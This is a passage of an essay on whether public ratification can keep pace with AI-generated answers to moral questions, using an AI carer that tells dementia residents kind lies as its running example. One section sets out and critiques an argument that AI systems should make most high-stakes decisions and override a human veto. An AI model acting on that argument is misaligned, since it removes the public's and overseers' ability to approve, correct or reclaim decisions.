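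Defenders can reply that nobody has to check every step. Residents could review a random sample of the delegate's decisions each month and sit for a new interview each year. If they rejected more than an agreed share of the sample, the delegate would lose its powers until someone had corrected it. Human representatives drift too, and voters usually get to replace them only every few years. This is a good reply for decisions that people can reverse, but residents who learn from the March sample that the delegate misunderstood them in January may already have lost their houses.

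### Leaving the decision to wiser machines

The delegates in *Full-Stack Alignment* are meant to follow what people value. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) goes much further, arguing that AI systems should make most high-stakes decisions and revise their own values in response to moral argument. Bentham's Bulldog, who blogs under that name and wrote the essay while visiting Forethought, argues that these systems could be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change. He also argues that our society probably makes terrible moral errors, as every past society did, and that AI advice alone won't correct them because people often ignore moral conclusions they dislike.

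He would not do this with today's systems. Before any handover, he wants strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden motives, are good at philosophy, have stable preferences, will keep revising their values for good reasons, and have handled smaller tasks well, such as running a company. If the handover comes early, he would also like a legal way for humans to take power back.

He answers the objection that this disenfranchises humans by saying that voters already hand power to representatives. The comparison is limited because voters choose among rival candidates and can dismiss the winner at the next election. Under his proposal, the public would approve at most the handover itself, and perhaps not even that. He thinks the handover could happen gradually, as power passes from one generation to the next, though he expects some identifiable decisions along the way, such as giving AIs control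 of the legal system.

The public would not approve any of the answers the AIs then reached, and Bentham's Bulldog doesn't claim it would. Part of his case is that many of the most important decisions may be "ones that humans are opposed to making". So his proposal assumes, as Arneson does, that good enough results can make ratification unnecessary, rather than offering a faster way to ratify answers. Anyone who rejects that assumption has little reason to accept the handover.

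Bentham's Bulldog also rejects a human veto, comparing it to letting a beginner veto the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. But the beginner and Carlsen agree on what counts as winning, while the daughter who would veto a kind lie disagrees with the AI carer about what counts as a good outcome. If there are moral facts, he can reply that she is mistaken and that a wise enough AI would know it. Somebody would still have to decide which AI is wise enough. He suggests surveying professional philosophers, but they disagree with one another about many of the questions the AI would have to answer.

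His best argument concerns those who can't vote. He says that almost all future minds may be digital, and that a human electorate could neglect them as it now neglects wild animals. A resident with severe dementia similarly depends on what other people think they owe her. If voters ratify a rule that disadvantages her, it is legitimate only from the voters' point of view. This is a strong reason to give her an advocate at the hearing, perhaps an AI, but a further argument is needed to show that the advocate should decide.

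The legal process for taking power back might also be hard to use. Cosmos Institute recounts Tocqueville's argument that revolutionary France went wrong because the monarchy had managed local affairs for so long that citizens had lost the practice of governing themselves. A public that had left every hard decision to AI systems for thirty years might still have the right to take over, but few people would know how to make those decisions.

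### Approving the limits first

With an *advance mandate*, the public ratifies a method or a set of limits, and answers reached by that method or within those limits take effect without a new vote. Article 76 of the Italian constitution is a good model. It lets parliament delegate lawmaking to the government only if parliament sets guiding principles, a time limit and a clearly defined subject (Quirinale, *The Constitution of the Republic of Italy*, English text).

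Suppose the home's residents, their families and the council spend three months working out such a mandate. It lets the home change how its AI carer responds to residents' false beliefs for two years, subject to five conditions. Four come from the draft rule, such as trying distraction first and keeping a record for the family. The fifth is that the carer must never lie to a resident who objected to being lied to while she could still decide for herself.

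In the fourth month, researchers find that residents with poor hearing settle faster if the carer sings to them. This is clearly within the mandate. In the sixth month, they find that a widow asks fewer worried questions if the carer says her husband is at work than if it says he is away with their son. Some families may dislike this, but they approved fictions of this kind, so it is within the mandate too. In the ninth month, the company offers to have the carer answer in the dead husband's own voice. The offer meets all five conditions, but hardly anyone who voted will have imagined it, so their vote would be hard to count as approval.

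A mandate therefore counts as approval only of the kinds of answer voters could foresee. Before the vote, the home could test this by asking the company and its critics to find the most disturbing practices the draft would allow, and showing these to the voters. AI systems would be good at finding them. If the husband's voice horrified people, they could add a sixth condition, but if they heard about it and voted yes anyway, they would have approved it.

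A mandate to "do whatever is best for the residents" would fail the test. It rules out only what the people running the home think is bad, so voters could not learn from any list of examples what they were agreeing to. Handing all high-stakes decisions to morally reflective AIs gives them the same kind of mandate over the whole world.

Narrower mandates can still expand. A week after the attacks of 11 September 2001, an American law authorised the president to use force against those responsible and anyone who had harboured them. In 2014 the Obama administration relied on that law to fight Islamic State, a group that had broken with al-Qaeda and played no part in the attacks. Congress had never voted for that war. This can happen without bad faith, because each new use can look like a small step from the last.

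The 2001 law had no expiry date, and presidents largely decided for themselves how far it reached. A better mandate would avoid both mistakes. In the home, a panel of relatives could meet each month to decide whether doubtful proposals were within the mandate's limits, and send those that weren't to a vote. The proposal about the husband's voice would wait a few weeks for the panel, and somewhat longer if it went to a vote. The panel might also come to interpret the limits too loosely, but the mandate would expire after two years unless people renewed it.

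Mandates could also close much of the ratification gap. In the earlier illustration, research produced 40 answers a year that needed ratification, and parliament could ratify 7.3. If parliament voted on mandates instead, it could keep up if each mandate covered 5.5 answers on average. If a mandate took twice as long to debate as a single answer, it would have to cover 11. Mandates that broad seem realistic for the details of dementia care, but not for the rights of digital minds, where people may want to vote on nearly every answer.

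### Acting now and voting later

Governments often put a rule into force before the people entitled to approve it have done so. These arrangements differ in how long the rule lasts if nobody does anything more.

Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states can agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. Unless they agree otherwise, a state can stop applying it by notifying the others that it does not intend to join. The International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) says provisional application is useful when a matter is urgent or states want to build trust, but is not "a means of bypassing domestic procedures".

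Under Article 77 of the Italian constitution, the government can issue a decree with the force of law in extraordinary cases of necessity and urgency, but must submit it to parliament the same day. If parliament does not convert the decree into an ordinary law within 60 days, it loses its effect retroactively. Parliament may then pass a separate law to settle the legal consequences.

A *sunset clause* makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. Legislators may have passed the law in a hurry, and the clause requires them or their successors to reconsider it.

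| Arrangement | When the rule takes effect | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional application of a treaty | On an agreed date before ratification | The rule usually stays |
| Italian decree-law | Once the government has issued it | The rule lapses after 60 days, back to its start |
| Law with a sunset clause | After a first vote | The rule lapses on the set date, but its past effects stand |

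The default for unreviewed rules matters more as the number of rules grows. Suppose a country puts all 40 answers a year into force provisionally, but its parliament can still properly review only 7.3. Depending on the default, the other 33 or so either lapse, including some good ones, or stay in force without anyone having approved them. Provisional rules let people act on an answer sooner, but they don't give the public more time to consider it.

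The EU's trade agreement with Canada shows how long a provisional rule can last. Most of it has applied since September 2017. The Cypriot parliament voted against it in 2020 and the French Senate in 2024, but it continued to apply because neither government gave formal notice to stop. A state can also owe large sums under a treaty it never ratified. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 and agreed to apply it provisionally, but never ratified it. Because of that agreement, arbitrators ordered Russia in 2014 to pay more than $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos.

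### Does anyone really review the rule?

Italy offers the most evidence, because its governments now use decrees routinely. By the lower house's count, 32 of the 104 laws that parliament passed in 2025 converted decrees and 24 approved treaties (Camera dei deputati, *Riepilogo annuale leggi per iniziativa*, 2026). Excluding the treaty laws, conversions made up 40% of the total. Di Costanzo (2025) finds that the number of conversions has risen across three successive parliaments.

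Members do change the decrees. Camera dei deputati's *Riepilogo emendamenti approvati nella conversione di decreti-legge al 13 luglio 2026* (2026) records 123 amendments to a 2023 decree on Italy's EU-funded recovery plan, though only four to a migration decree from the same year. The first chamber to receive a decree may therefore review it seriously, but the second usually has little time left. Camera dei deputati's *Conversione di decreti-legge al 13 luglio 2026* (2026) shows that eight decrees converted between March and May 2023 each had only one reading in each chamber, so the second chamber accepted the text it received in all eight cases.

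Governments can also attach serious consequences to rejecting a decree. By an opposition count in 2026, the Meloni government had issued 126 decrees in three and a half years. Twelve had lapsed, and 60 had passed through confidence votes, in which rejecting the decree would also have brought down the government. A government can still save the contents of a lapsed decree by moving them into another one. Until the Constitutional Court stopped the practice in 1996, governments often reissued decrees that parliament had not converted.

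In its 2009 report *Fast-track Legislation*, the UK House of Lords Constitution Committee accepted that passing laws unusually fast is sometimes necessary, but warned that it leaves less time for scrutiny and gives outsiders fewer chances to influence the law. The committee wanted ministers to explain why each part of a fast-track bill was urgent, how outsiders had been able to contribute and, if the bill had no sunset clause, why not. The government agreed to answer such questions in the notes that accompany these bills.

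However, an explanation does not create more time. In April 2014, the EU's highest court struck down the rules that made phone companies keep customers' records. The British government took 97 days to introduce a replacement, and parliament then had four days to pass it. The committee criticised this contrast. Parliament was rushed partly because the government had delayed, so a faster civil service could have given parliament more time.

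The 2014 law did have a sunset clause, which worked well. The law was due to expire at the end of 2016, and ministers could not extend it with a simple vote. An independent reviewer studied the subject, a committee of both houses examined a draft of the replacement, and parliament then debated the bill for almost nine months. Privacy campaigners disliked the result, but the review was hardly a formality.

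The Coronavirus Act of 2020 worked less well. It became law six days after its introduction, and the House of Commons had to vote every six months on whether to keep its temporary powers. At the first review, in September 2020, members had 90 minutes to debate and could only keep or end the powers as a whole. They kept them by 330 votes to 24. Many who wanted changes must have voted to keep the powers, because the alternative was to lose all of them during a pandemic.

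The British cases suggest that a later review is less likely to be a formality if legislators have to pass a new text instead of renewing the old one, have months to do it, and have evidence they lacked the first time. An AI system could assemble that evidence quickly, but it could not make a government schedule the debate.

### Voting after the fact

The main objection to approving rules after they take effect is that the rules have by then changed the situation in which people vote. The EU and the United Kingdom began applying their trade agreement on 1 January 2021, and the European Parliament did not consent until late April, when members approved it by 660 votes to 5. They might have approved it in December too, but by April they had little choice, because businesses had adapted to the agreement and rejecting it would have left the two sides without one.

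A provisional rule can also give people experience that no briefing could provide, so some of this bias is just learning. Stockholm charged drivers to enter the city centre from January to July 2006. Most residents had opposed the idea beforehand, but queues shrank visibly and opinion shifted. The city then switched the charge off, and in September, with traffic back to normal, a narrow majority voted to bring it back. Voters had experienced the charge but could still reject it without anyone having to dismantle anything. However, people in several neighbouring towns, who also paid the charge, voted against it in their own referendums.

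The home could copy this by letting the AI carer use kind fictions for 60 days, stopping them for 30, and then asking the families to vote. The families would have seen the carer with and without the fictions, and a no vote would not take away something residents were still receiving. The company would also have less chance to make 40 homes dependent on a feature before anyone had approved it.

However, a pause can't undo everything. A city can refund a charge, and the Italian parliament can treat a lapsed decree as if it had never existed. But if the home's rule lapses on day 60, the widow may still half remember being told that her husband is away with their son. The next morning she may ask when he is coming back, and the carer will no longer be allowed to give the answer it gave the day before.

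## Starting early, limiting what AI decides, or slowing research

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei contrasts the speed of AI progress with the slowness of political institutions, which he compares to Treebeard, the tree-like giant in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. In Tolkien's story, though, Treebeard and his kind deliberate for three days and then win their battle, because two hobbits reached them early enough. If the public can't deliberate much faster, it could likewise start sooner. Failing that, developers could let AI systems decide less, or slow the research.

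### Begin with the slowest step

In project planning, the *critical path* is the longest chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before. Speeding up any other step doesn't make the project finish sooner.

Suppose the rule on lying needs *R* months of research, *P* months of preparation that doesn't depend on the answer, such as setting up an assembly, and *A* months of hearings and voting that do depend on it. One after another, these take *R* + *P* + *A* months. If preparation runs alongside the research, they take

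max(*R*, *P*) + *A*

If a rule needs 12 months of research, 10 of preparation and 6 of approval, doing the research and preparation at the same time cuts the total from 28 months to 18. If AI then shortens the research to one month, the overlap saves only one month, cutting the total from 17 months to 16, because preparation still takes 10. To save more, the council has to begin preparing before the research starts. If it has finished preparing by then, the rule takes seven months from the start of research.

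This affects what researchers should do today. A small team, for example, might be able to do only one job at a time and expect an AI system in a year that will do the research in a month. If the team does the research first, it spends 12 months on that and 10 more preparing, and the council votes six months later, in month 28. If it prepares first, it finishes in month 10, the AI system completes the research in month 13, and the council votes in month 19. If the AI system never arrives, or its research turns out to be useless, preparing first still takes 10 + 12 + 6 = 28 months, the same as doing the research first.

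The same reasoning applies to any work that moves at human speed even when AI does it, such as a study that follows residents for two years. Training people to tell good AI-written arguments about honesty from bad ones also takes years. A literature review or a tenth draft of the rule can probably wait.

The example assumes that early preparation stays useful. But assembly members move away or forget what they learned, and some early research may be needed to find out what to prepare for. The advice is therefore to move some effort towards slow human work, and it would be a mistake for every philosopher to stop writing to organise assemblies.

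### What can start without an answer

A council can agree on who will vote, how large a majority a rule needs and how a losing side can reopen the question. These procedures are easier to settle early, when nobody knows which side they will help.

Starting early can also mean setting up the deliberating body in advance. In 2019 the parliament of Belgium's German-speaking community created a permanent council of 24 citizens, which picks subjects and convenes an assembly chosen by lot for each one. The first assembly dealt with nursing care. Ireland spent 78 days setting up its Assembly, and a standing body would avoid most of that delay for each new question. Lobbyists could also target a standing body more easily, which is a reason to replace its members often.

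Public education can start early too. If the night-shift worker needs four of her 12 hours to learn how dementia and AI carers work, she can spend them before anyone drafts a rule. At an hour a week, she then needs eight weeks after the draft appears instead of 12, plus the time for the trial. If Torges is right that people change their values only through experience and practice, this kind of preparation should start first. Families who have lived with a simple AI carer for two years will bring experience to the hearing that a briefing could not give them.

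But people can't weigh objections to a rule or watch a machine that doesn't exist yet. The son who opposes all lying can't agree in advance to accept a defeat whose terms he doesn't know, except by approving a mandate with clear limits. These steps must therefore wait until the end, and they include most of what gives the losing side a reason to accept the result.

### Settling the wrong question

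A public that starts early may answer a question that researchers later find was badly framed. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted systems mainly by their intended use. ChatGPT came out the next year with no single intended use, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations, which they could do because the act had not yet passed. Similarly, a town that voted in 2021 on whether care robots may lie might have said no, and later found that the useful question was which false beliefs a carer may leave uncorrected.

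Karnofsky (2024) discusses a version of this problem in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warning that premature rules about AI risk could be ill-conceived and obstruct progress, but also that research on the risks could easily take decades to mature. He therefore favours rules that companies publish early, mark as provisional and keep revising. He suggests that critics should worry less about whether the first version is rigorous and more about how often companies revise it.

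A company can change its own policy quickly, but a public decision is harder to reopen. After a year of public debate, people have taken sides, groups have raised money, and anyone who asks to reconsider the question seems unwilling to accept the result. An early public decision would need a review date from the start, and even then the way the question was first framed would probably influence the second debate.

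This is a good reason to delay votes on content, but a weak one against agreeing on procedure or educating people. Leaving the framing to researchers also has risks. For example, they may spend two years studying when an AI carer may lie, and then find that the residents mostly wanted to know who listens to the recordings.

### Keeping unratified answers out of force

A report that recommends kind lies leads to no deception until a carer acts on it. If developers built only narrowly aligned systems, which do what their overseers intend, AI could produce any number of answers about honesty without putting them into practice. The ratification gap might then grow by 33 answers a year without doing harm. For this to work, people would also have to avoid choices they couldn't reverse. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, is inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment that AI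 would make easier, even for people who want to make them. He accepts that this is paternalistic, but he worries that someone persuaded of a bad idea could have an AI system lock it in before she has had a chance to reconsider.

The reply is that a narrow system embodies contested values too. Somebody has to decide whose intentions it follows, and in a nursing home the ward manager, the daughter and the widow may all want different things. It also needs a default for when nobody has given an instruction, since the widow will ask about her husband whether or not the council has met. Somebody also has to choose which instructions, if any, it refuses. A system that refuses none in effect gives priority to the ward manager's wishes, because she types the instructions.

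I think the reply is right, but most of the response still stands. A full account of honesty would cover far more than whose instructions count and what the carer should do when there are none. A home could ratify answers to those two questions within months and set the rest aside.

Reversibility is harder to rely on, because choices become more difficult to undo as homes let staff go and residents come to depend on a feature such as the dead husband's voice. Anyone who defends a choice as reversible should therefore say how long it will stay reversible, and check again before that time is up.

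### An extra year or two

Most current proposals to slow AI are about safety, and mention public deliberation only as a further benefit. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. According to the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, they wanted the "option to buy time" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for it, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. This applies critical-path reasoning to slowing itself. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also say that their preferred version, which would move company resources away from the riskiest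 research once AI passed a set threshold, will be impossible without preparation now, although they are not certain that its benefits would outweigh its downsides.

No company wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that the industry may have to pace development to give society time to "harden" around new capabilities. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe and asked the companies to work together on it (New York State Assembly, 2026).

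A week later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time for alignment. He added that society must have a say in how people use the technology and that more time for public deliberation would surely be good. He thought slowing down made little sense in 2023 because researchers couldn't have learned much about the dangers from such weak models. That may be true of alignment research, but a standing citizens' assembly didn't need a capable model to begin work, and one that started in 2023 would have had three years of practice by now.

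A year or two is less time than any of the four public procedures took. The shortest, Ireland's, took 29 months. A similar process without the avoidable delays might take about 15 months, which would fit if the public started at once and took on only a few questions. In the earlier illustration, parliament could ratify about 15 answers in two years.

Pacing might not slow value research, however. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, an analysis for Forethought, defines pacing as running frontier AI research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. Models already in use could still produce 40 answers a year, or 80 in two years, and companies might have more computing power to spare for this work. The ratification gap would keep growing, but the public would gain time before more capable systems raise new questions and can act on the old ones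 with much greater effect.

At the end of November, Amodei published a second essay with specific numbers. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei also wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days to stop a model from developing its own successor without human involvement. For now, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models.

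*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) finds this hopelessly inadequate. Häggström had earlier compared the September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks slowing to 85 would have been more accurate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude will bring AI to a dangerous level. Six 14-day waits total 84 days, about as long as Ireland took to set up its Assembly. The proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days is closer to a useful length for the public, since the Irish referendum campaign lasted 58 days, but the public would need a question to consider when the wait began.

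### What slowing would cost the United States

Parrack accepts the safety case for pacing and asks whether the United States could slow down without losing its advantage over China. He thinks it could, because that advantage comes mainly from having about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than from its research being a few months ahead. He also argues that pacing may slow development only a little, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months.

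Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. Since 1.9 is close to the square root of 3.5, research speed seems to rise roughly with the square root of computing power. If this holds more generally, it implies how much research computing a company would have to give up for Amodei's extra time. Suppose critical capabilities are two years away at full speed. To take three years instead, a company would have to work at two-thirds speed, using (2/3)² or 44% of its research computing. It would still have about 1.6 times as much as its Chinese rival. To take four years, it could use only 25%, which would leave it with slightly less than the rival. So one extra year looks feasible on Parrack's figures and two looks marginal, though this relies heavily on a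 single rough estimate and leaves out the lead the company starts with.

China might slow down too, because its companies would have fewer American advances to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. Restricting American companies' computing power would therefore shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. Holding finished models back from release for longer would shrink it even less, because Chinese companies would also have to wait for them.

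Delayed release is the worse option for public deliberation, though, because it would lengthen the head start that a company's staff already have with each new model.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, accepts that the American lead matters but thinks a year or two is far too little time. He believes that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, much longer than the lead, and will therefore probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate that agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* criticizes him for never saying whether he would want one if every relevant country joined.

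Both set the length of the delay by what safety requires, so the public would get only whatever time was left over unless its approval was also a condition. A statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 included that condition. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and scientific consensus that it would be safe. It set no date, so the public could take as long as it liked. No government has offered that much time. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected even Amodei's slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Beijing called it a "Cold War playbook".

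Slowing research also depends on the procedures that research is supposed to wait for, such as lawmaking. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei concedes "passing laws can take time" and wants companies to agree on standards in the meantime. Company standards would be quicker, but the public would then have time to deliberate only as long as a few companies chose to allow it.

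### Competing while people think

Christiano proposes separating deliberation from competition, so that people would lose less by waiting. He imagines two competitors, Alice and Bob, who haven't yet worked out what they want. They could agree to stop competing while they think, but they would have to halt economic development as well as fighting, since either could give one of them an advantage later. Under his proposal, Alice's AI system instead earns money and keeps her safe, Bob's does the same for him, and neither system commits its owner to any particular use of what it gains. When Alice has made up her mind, perhaps ten years later, she tells her system what to do with her share.

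This depends on narrow alignment, because it requires AI systems that do what their owners want. It would let a country deliberate slowly without losing influence to one that didn't deliberate.

Using AI to offset the competitive losses from deliberation works less well when the contested choice is what attracts customers. Suppose one care home spends a year debating whether its AI carer may use the voice of a resident's dead husband, while a home across town adopts the feature at once and draws away half the first home's new residents. An AI system could try to make up the loss by improving the food, but the first home will still lose if families care more about how the voice calms their parents. In that case, only a rule that binds both homes would help.

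Persuasion is another difficulty, and Christiano says he has no clean answer to it. Alice can't deliberate well without talking to other people, but every conversation gives Bob's system a chance to manipulate her. If her own system blocks anything that might change her mind, she will learn nothing.

Wei Dai doubts that people would deliberate well even if the separation succeeded. He suspects that competition has helped keep human reasoning sound, since societies that misunderstood the world tended to lose to those that didn't. Without that pressure, beliefs might drift as fashions in clothing do. Christiano agrees that competition is a check and finds removing it scary, but he has seen little evidence of permanent decline. He guessed that failures of deliberation would reduce the future's potential value by about 20%, with half of that loss coming from mistakes that the wisest people now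 alive could avoid. Dai guessed that the loss would easily exceed 50%. Neither had data to support his guess, and it is hard to imagine what data would settle the disagreement.

### Who pays for the wait

Delay makes little difference over the very long run, but it can matter a great deal to people alive now. Christiano estimates that delaying the settlement of space by a year would lose around a billionth of its value. But a woman with advanced dementia may have two years left, so a rule that arrives in three would be too late to help her. Amodei, who is asking for a delay, begins his September essay with his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

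Parrack's kind of pacing would reduce some of this harm, because hospitals and homes could keep using the AI they have. Urgent cases could also get a provisional rule. But some people would still go without treatments or better care that faster research would have produced, and they can't get that time back. Defenders of waiting have to claim that it prevents more harm than it causes. That claim is plausible for a decision that nobody could undo, but much less plausible for a rule about one nursing home.

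Delay also favours people who prefer the status quo. Human carers already tell kind lies every day without public approval, so a council that bans an AI carer from doing the same until it has ratified a rule is holding the AI to a stricter standard. Applying the test for status quo bias that Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in 2006 would mean asking people who want to wait whether they would also suspend the human practice until the vote. If not, they need a further reason, and they may have one, since a single model's behaviour can spread to thousands of homes at once.

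Robin Hanson criticizes the long reflection, which its proponents thought might last thousands of years. He argues that people who had lived for centuries in a world that permitted only discussion would come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could block every proposal to do so, and it might never end. Others reply that this would still be better than extinction, or than letting competition reshape human values unchecked. Hanson rejects the second claim because he sees much to value in the future that competition might produce.

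A related criticism is that people would reason less well in a society that stopped growing. Engineers and traders find out when they are wrong, but philosophers may not, and if people could get richer only at someone else's expense, they would use moral arguments mainly to claim a larger share. This seems a serious problem for a static world, but it hardly applies to a two-year slowdown in which shops, hospitals and laboratories carry on as usual. Hanson also allows that people might slow change in a few limited areas for limited times.

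His worry about vetoes still applies to short delays, since anyone who gains from one will ask for another. But a delay with a sunset clause is much harder to prolong than one that ends only when everybody agrees. The council would have to say in advance what happens if time runs out before it has decided. The company that sells the AI carer has a reason to drag out the hearings if the carer may tell kind lies once the delay ends, and the families who oppose all lying have the same reason if it may not.
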